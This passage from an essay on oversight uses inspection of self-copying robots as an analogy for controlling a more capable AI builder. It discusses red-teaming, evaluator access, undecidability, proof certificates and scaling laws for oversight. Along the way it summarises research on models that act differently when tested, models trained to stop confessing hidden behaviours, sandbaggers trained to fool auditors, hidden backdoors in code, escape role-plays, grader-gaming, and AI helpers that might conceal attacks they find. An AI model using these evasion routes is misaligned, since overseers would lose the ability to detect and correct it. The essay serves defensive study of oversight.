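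Inspectors can partly fix this by drawing the 300 at random from the builder's already approved machines, so that the 1% limit does apply to those machines. But even that is too many when a single self-copier can start an endless lineage, and reducing the limit to one in a million would take about three million failed attacks. The limit also doesn't cover the next machine, because a builder can submit honest designs until the inspectors relax.

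A failed attack is better evidence about how much effort and money an attack would take. It shows that six skilled people with $20,000 of parts could not get the robot past its rating in four weeks, which is useful if the main worry is a careless owner or a thief with similar resources. It is much weaker evidence about what the builder could do with it, since the builder knows what it put in the robot.

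Taylor and colleagues note that some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Part of the exercise should therefore take place on ordinary building sites, with real jobs and the usual tools, so that the robot has as few clues as possible that it is being tested.

### Testing the metric before it takes effect

A red team can start work before there are any products. Inspectors give it the draft metric and ask it to design a machine that scores low but does as much as possible. Fixing any flaw the team finds requires only a new draft. Once the metric is in force, correcting it means rescoring every approved machine and perhaps recalling some. The US government took a year to make its first correction to the chip rules.

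Early testing can't replace later testing, though, because the team has to guess how builders will respond to the metric, while real submissions show how builders do respond. The drawback of later testing is that builders learn from it too.

How much a builder learns from a refusal depends on what the inspectors tell it. Suppose a gamed design has 20 features that might give it away, and the builder can disguise each in two ways, only one of which works. If the inspectors name a failed feature each time they refuse the design, the builder needs at most 20 refusals to get all of them right. If they say only "refused", it may have to try about half a million of the 2²⁰ possible combinations. However, an honest builder needs the explanation to correct a real mistake.

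Experiments with AI models suggest that this kind of learning can go beyond the particular tests. To make their models harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues used automated questioning to get the models to confess their hidden behaviours. They then rewrote the confessions to remove the revealing parts and trained the models on the new versions. After this training, the models confessed far less often, even to questions that were not in the training data. The training worked better when it also penalised the original confessions, so a builder may learn more from an explanation of what gave a design away than from an example of a design that passed.

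The contest at the AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. In a practice round, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and made no false accusations. The other team saw that models instructed to underperform made suspicious mistakes, so for the main round it trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, and the auditors did far worse. Feedback from the practice round was only part of the reason. The other team had made only a token effort in practice, and for the main round it also gave its honest models some distracting habits.

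Inspectors can slow this learning by describing the general problem without revealing the attack, and by limiting resubmissions. They can also reserve some attacks for final designs and never explain those results. An honest builder will sometimes waste months on a refusal it doesn't understand, so it would be worth letting builders appeal to a second team.

### What outside testers can see and publish

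A red team's work also depends on its terms of access, which the builder's owner may want to control. AI companies have been negotiating such terms with outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

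METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done on quite different terms. It was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Readers could see all of METR's reasoning, but that reasoning relied on Anthropic's own account.

The new access let METR check more evidence, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

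The access did lead to a conclusion that outsiders could not have reached. The evaluators in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a related gap between the public and private versions of the company's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher.

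OpenAI also defends redaction as a way to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). A company could go further by limiting evaluators to an agreed scope or requiring them to delay publication.

Each of these conditions would matter in a test of machines. If the agreed scope leaves out the control software, a failed attack does not show whether that software hides a welding routine. Machines that double every month would multiply eightfold during a three-month delay in publishing a successful attack, so the team needs the right to warn the inspectors immediately, regardless of any limits on publication.

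How a red team is paid also needs to be settled, because a team that relied on the builder's owner for its next contract would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund embedded evaluators, and that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

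A successful attack on an approved robot is a set of instructions for making a self-copier, so the team would have to redact some of its findings even if builders had no trade secrets. It could still publish the result, the hours and parts it used, its detection rate on planted designs, and whether anything it withheld affects the conclusion. Outsiders would have to take the attack itself on trust unless a second team, with the same access and a different employer, repeated it.

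## Which defences hold when the builder is more capable than its inspectors?

A second red team can expose carelessness or bias in the first, but both will miss a trick that neither can think of. How much this matters depends on what a defence requires of the people who run it.

Some defences need inspectors to understand the design. A fleet assessment works only if they know what each machine can make, and a red team can try only the attacks it thinks of. Other defences need honest measurements. A safety margin, a set of metrics and a repeat inspection all compare numbers, so a product that can lower its own measurements defeats them. A few defences need neither, such as limiting the machines by cutting off a material, a power supply or a broadcast.

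Even these limits often depend on an assumption about which designs are possible. The salt switch for Ellery and Eiben's lunar robots works only if no robot can do without salt, and a builder that knows more chemistry than the inspectors may find a substitute. The firmest limits come from the conservation of matter and energy, since no builder can make a tonne of robots from 900 kg of material.

Inspectors have a better chance against a more capable builder when they limit a fleet's power supply than when they judge its design. Suppose a fleet gets all its power from one cable that carries at most 10 kilowatts, or 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilogram of robot takes 20 kilowatt-hours to make, the fleet can make about four one-tonne robots a year. A more capable builder might cut the energy needed to a quarter, which would allow about 17, but growth would still be linear because every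 new robot draws on the same cable. The limit fails if the robots find another source of power, such as sunlight, so inspectors have to make sure the cable remains the only one.

### The six defences compared

In this table, the capability gap is small if the inspectors could have designed the builder's machines themselves, given more time. It is moderate if they could not have designed them but can follow an explanation of how they work, and large if they cannot follow the explanation. Nobody has tested how the six defences compare at different gaps, so the ratings are the author's own assessment.

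| Defence | Small gap | Moderate gap | Large gap | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Works if wide | Works for things that are hard to hide, such as mass | Fails for anything that depends on software | a product can hide more of its level than the margin allows for |
| Several metrics | Works fairly well | Helps if some metrics are secret or physical | Adds little | one change lowers every score |
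| Fleet assessment | Works | Works if inspectors count every doubtful manufacturing step as possible | Works only for fleets with very few inputs | the fleet can make something that the inspectors thought it couldn't |
| Lifetime monitoring | Works if frequent | Catches physical signs, such as missing parts | Catches only what crosses a guarded boundary | machines copy themselves out of sight, or faster than inspectors can find them |
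| Instructions outside the machine | Works | Works for machines without spare memory or sensors | Works for very simple machines if the builder can't transmit | machines can store the instructions, work them out or get them from someone else |
| Adversarial testing | Finds most flaws | Finds some flaws | Finds flaws only by luck | the builder knows an attack that the team doesn't |

Monitoring and adversarial testing can prove that a machine is dangerous however much more capable the builder is than its inspectors, but finding nothing becomes weaker evidence of safety as that gap grows. The defences that still work at a large gap do so only for a narrow range of machines or behind a boundary, and they don't rely on inspectors judging a complicated machine correctly.

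### Can any inspector rate every design?

A more pessimistic argument is that the size of the gap hardly matters, because nobody could do the inspectors' job:

1. No general procedure can decide what every program will do.
2. What a machine builds depends on its program.
3. So no general procedure can decide what every machine will build.
4. A machine's level is supposed to track what it can build.
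5. So no inspector can rate every design correctly.

The first premise comes from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved a similar result for self-copying programs, summarised in Sayama's *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*. Suppose a test could correctly determine whether any program copies itself. Someone could then write a program that runs the test on itself and copies itself only if the result is that it does not, so either result would be wrong. Sayama points out that the same trick works for any other behaviour. A robot could do something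 similar by carrying the inspectors' test, running it on its own blueprints, and copying itself only if it passes.

The conclusion is correct if "every design" includes machines with unlimited memory. Real controllers have a finite number of possible states, so inspectors could in principle check them all, but even 1,000 bytes of memory have about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states, far too many to check in practice. Limiting the question to a fixed period helps more. Perhaps nobody can decide whether a robot will *ever* copy itself, but simulating ten years in one fully specified place would show whether it does so there in that time. Inspectors would still have to choose which places to simulate.

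The second premise leaves out the machine's body. A controller attached only to a water pump can't build anything, whatever its program, so inspectors can rate the pump without reading the controller's code.

Sayama's own argument is about the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve it. In his original proof, a machine that is supposed to solve a problem of this kind has to examine its own description. To find out what it will do, it has to work out what it does when it does so, and so on without end. Sayama noticed that replacing "compute the behaviour of" with "construct" turns this into von Neumann's design, in which a machine with its own blueprints builds a copy that also has them, and the copy builds another.

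This shows that the two processes have the same form. It doesn't prove that inspectors can't recognise a self-copying machine, which they could often do easily, and it gives them no new reason to think that a particular design is hard to judge. Sayama considers his argument more fundamental than Cohen's because it makes self-replication a cause of undecidability and not just an example of it. That is an interpretation of Turing's proof, and Cohen's result is more relevant to inspection.

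The comparison does illustrate a problem with testing a builder by watching what it builds. The inspectors get their answer if the lineage ends or if a machine makes a working copy of itself. But if each generation differs from the last, they may watch for a very long time without learning whether the lineage will end.

### Accepting only designs that inspectors can analyse

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every design correctly, but not one that approves the designs it can show to be safe and refuses the rest. Such a procedure would refuse the robot that carries the inspectors' own test, along with many harmless robots.

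The Linux operating system uses its eBPF verifier to check small programs that users want to run inside its core. The verifier examines the possible paths through each program and rejects any program that it cannot show will finish and use only permitted memory. Programmers whose harmless programs are rejected usually rewrite them in a simpler form.

Inspectors could require every product to follow a fixed sequence of movements. If a controller always makes the same 10,000 movements, one simulation shows what it does to a given set of parts. If it also chooses between two movements at 40 points, depending on a sensor reading, there are about a trillion possible sequences. If it can learn, the inspectors may not be able to list the possibilities.

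Freitas and Merkle give some reason to think useful replicators could be this simple. Von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve to do more complex tasks, so he needed a universal constructor. A safe replicator doesn't need to evolve, so it can have a simpler, less capable design. They also suggest giving it a blueprint that describes the finished machine, instead of a recipe of building steps. A mutation early in a recipe can change the whole product, which creates larger variations for selection to act on. Inspectors could also compare a blueprint with the machine more easily, part by part.

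The drawback is that inspectors would have to refuse most of the machines that make a capable builder useful. For example, a robot that repairs unfamiliar equipment could not qualify, because it has to learn and improvise. Some of this loss may be temporary, since better methods of analysis would let inspectors approve more designs.

Simple parts can also combine in surprising ways. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few short rules, and enthusiasts have built patterns in it that copy themselves. A capable builder would search the combinations of permitted parts far more thoroughly than the people who wrote the list. Inspectors therefore need a proof that no machine or group of machines the list allows can copy itself.

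### Why checking can be easier than designing

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer in an afternoon.

*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, informally describes the general question as whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most computer scientists think the answer is no, which would mean some solutions are much easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

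A builder seeking approval has to show that its product has no way to copy itself. Failing to find one is not enough, so the builder needs a proof that covers every case. Such a proof can be much harder to check than a single example, such as the two factors Frank Nelson Cole multiplied in 1903 to show that 2^67 − 1 is not prime. Some harmless machines may have no proof short enough to check, and inspectors would have to refuse them.

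AI systems can now write very difficult proofs that something doesn't exist. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. Both prove VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. They show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size. Anthropic's proof shows that for an *n* × *n* grid the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*, which eventually exceeds any power of *n*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

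Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's paper was 70 pages long and came with 73,000 lines of Lean code, while OpenAI's code was 440,000 lines long. Lean can check the proofs without any of the insight that went into finding them. Aaronson says Lean certifies them to a much higher standard than mathematicians normally demand of a published paper.

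People don't have to understand a proof for this to work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate answers. That proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and called part of the proof "some alien craziness".

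People still have to understand what the proof is supposed to prove. 凤凰网 notes that Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one described in the paper, or whether someone has left out a condition or changed a definition. Checking this is usually much less work than reading the proof. For another set of ten AI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says that a reader can check the translation by reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages. Lean's own leaderboard divides the work the same way, with careful review of new problems and automatic checking of solutions.

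A reader of a machine-verified proof also has to check its assumptions. A software package called *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. It adds two axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, and describes both as classical results. But Aaronson still treats the problem as open, and puts the chance that P ≠ NP at 96%. Another package, *P vs NP* (2026), is more informative because it names the premise its result depends on and labels it "UNPROVED". Inspectors should insist on this kind of disclosure.

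### What a machine's certificate would have to state

A certificate that a robot can't copy itself would have to include at least:

- the robot's complete design, including its program and how much each part may vary
- everything it could obtain where it works, including power, scrap and help from other machines
- the exact claim, for example that no sequence of actions over the next ten years could produce a second robot able to copy itself
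- how wear, damage, repairs and software updates could change the robot, with a proof that the claim would still hold
- the physical laws and manufacturing methods that the proof assumes.

A program like Lean could check that the claim follows from the rest of the certificate. Inspectors would still have to take apart the robot in the crate to check that it matches the design, and visit the site to check that the description of it is accurate.

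Suppose a proof shows that a robot can't copy itself because it can't wind motors. The site description lists steel, sand and cable, and every step of the proof is correct. But the robot takes motors from old washing machines in a scrapyard next door. The proof gives no protection because it assumes there are no motors within the robot's reach.

Even a search that can't plan ahead can find physical effects its designers did not account for. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit was in effect a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A builder that knows much more physics than its inspectors could exploit such effects on purpose.

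Inspectors with a certificate therefore don't have to understand the design, but they still have to understand its surroundings. They should write the site description and the list of physical assumptions themselves, because a builder could choose assumptions or describe the site in a way that makes a false claim easy to prove. They can also assume that more is available than they have found, as in the closure test, but a builder might still know of a method that even a generous list omits. The safest site has very little in it, such as a sealed room with a meter on the power cable, whereas a certificate for a robot that wanders through a city would need a description of the city.

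### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Few machines will come with a complete proof, so inspectors also need to know how quickly ordinary oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this in games between language models, in which one side, the Guard, tried to detect or stop the other, the Houdini.

The ratings used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings as a Guard and a Houdini in each game. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's and the overseer can use intermediate models to help close the gap.

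| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | work out which player in a group is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for Debate is less impressive than it looks. The chance of success generally fell further as the capability gap increased.

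In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped Guards but hardly helped Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than Guards did, because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker models.

In a simpler game that Engels and colleagues used to test their method, models' ratings levelled off once the models had found the best strategy. Two players take turns to add between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16, however clever the opponent is. Inspectors should look for tasks where additional intelligence also stops mattering, such as counting the motors in a sealed crate, rather than tasks such as predicting what an unfamiliar controller will do.

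Inspectors could also try to close a large capability gap in stages. They would check a machine slightly more capable than themselves, use it to check a more capable one, and continue up to the builder. Every stage has to succeed, so this helps only if the overseer has an advantage against an equally capable opponent.

In the formulas from Engels and colleagues, the success of oversight depends heavily on that advantage. Suppose an extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. If an overseer and an equally capable opponent are evenly matched and the capability gap is 400 points, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages of 200 points succeed only 6% of the time. But if the overseer has a 1,000-point advantage over an equally capable opponent and the gap is also 1,000 points, a single stage succeeds half the time and six stages succeed 95% of the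 time. A chain of overseers is therefore promising for checking proofs but much less so for judging unfamiliar designs.

These games are simpler than real inspection, and the models deceived one another because the researchers told them to. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a machine early in the chain that sided with the builder could vouch for every machine after it.

Even a small failure rate matters if inspectors face the same risk repeatedly. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time after which there is an even chance that oversight has failed permanently. If each test has a probability *p* of such a failure and tests are a time *τ* apart, the half-life is

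*τ* × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*).

If each monthly test has a 10% chance of failure, the half-life is between six and seven months. With a 1% chance, it is 69 months, or just under six years. Under the lower-level rule, approving a machine whose descendants nobody could stop would be a permanent failure.

### Can AI help the inspectors?

Inspectors could narrow the gap by using their own AI systems, but AI systems were still unreliable judges of research in 2026. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. An estimated 77% of human judgements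 agreed with the resulting labels. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels (guessing would give 50%).

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so most of the models' scores can't be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best at practical tasks, so greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement of proposals.

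The test is an imperfect guide to inspection. Researchers often disagreed before discussing the proposals, so the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered view. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

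*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to inspection. It paired experiments from published papers with slightly altered versions, each with a deliberate flaw in its method. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder version in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Some of its errors may be due to invalid pairs, since a human check suggested that only about 86% were valid. But the answers of the models tested also depended heavily on which version came first, and the models favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

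A builder could exploit this preference by giving a robot designed to game the metric a detailed blueprint and an ordinary layout. The builder might learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone, because such designs get approved. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

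AI can help much more with work that inspectors can check. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can delegate tasks with easily verified results even to AI systems they don't trust. For example, an AI system could write the proof for a certificate, and Lean would check it. It could also look for ways to make an approved robot copy itself, and the inspectors could try each one. However, an AI system that wanted to protect the builder could find an attack and not report it, so inspectors should not treat a lack of reported attacks as evidence of safety.

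Automatic checks also help inspectors keep up with a fast builder. A team that needs a week to assess a design can't handle 1,000 designs a day, however good its judgement. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends making checks mechanical wherever possible and reserving human effort for decisions, which are rarer than changes. For machines, people could decide which kinds of design to allow, and a program could check whether each submission belongs to one of them.

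### When every layer depends on the same thing

Since each defence has weaknesses, inspectors could use all six and hope that one will catch what another misses. This works poorly if a single event can defeat several defences at once. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had more than ten backup diesel generators, but the 2011 tsunami left only one able to supply power.

Suppose one factory makes the control chips for a fleet of robots, and the robots can't make their own. The fleet assessment assumes they can't get chips elsewhere. Monitoring compares the number of chips on site with the factory's records. The robots' instructions are stored elsewhere because the robots have no spare chips to hold them. The red team tests the robots without extra chips because owners aren't supposed to be able to buy any. If a manager sells a crate of chips and changes the records, all four defences fail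 together. The safety margin and the metrics don't help either, because the inspectors took their measurements before the robots had the extra chips.

Defences can also fail together if they rely on the same inspectors. The same people might choose the metrics, set the margin, list the manufacturing steps and judge the red team's results. A builder that deceives, bribes or persuades them may defeat every defence they run. Using separate organisations makes bribery harder, but doesn't help if they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

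Suppose there is a 30% chance that the builder knows something that defeats every defence based on the inspectors' judgement. Adding another defence of the same kind won't reduce that risk. Adding a limit on power that has an independent 10% chance of failing would reduce the risk that all the defences fail to 3%. When the builder is much more capable than its inspectors, one such limit can therefore give more protection than several more defences based on the inspectors' judgement.

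To find shared weaknesses, inspectors can list the people, instruments, records and suppliers that each defence needs, then look for the smallest group of failures that would defeat every defence. Safety engineers call such a group a minimal cut set. If a failure at the chip factory alone would defeat every defence, the scheme has in effect one layer, however many defences it includes.

A defence's strength also depends on what happens when inspectors do nothing. If a fleet keeps its power until someone orders a shutdown, the builder only has to keep inspectors from noticing a problem. If the power goes off every week unless two separate organisations renew it, the builder has to satisfy both of them every week. Weekly renewal will sometimes stop useful work for no good reason.

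The power limit also depends on who runs the power station. If the builder's products can run the station more cheaply than people can, the station's owners will have a reason to let them. The builder may then control the supply that was supposed to limit it, even though the cable and the meter still work.
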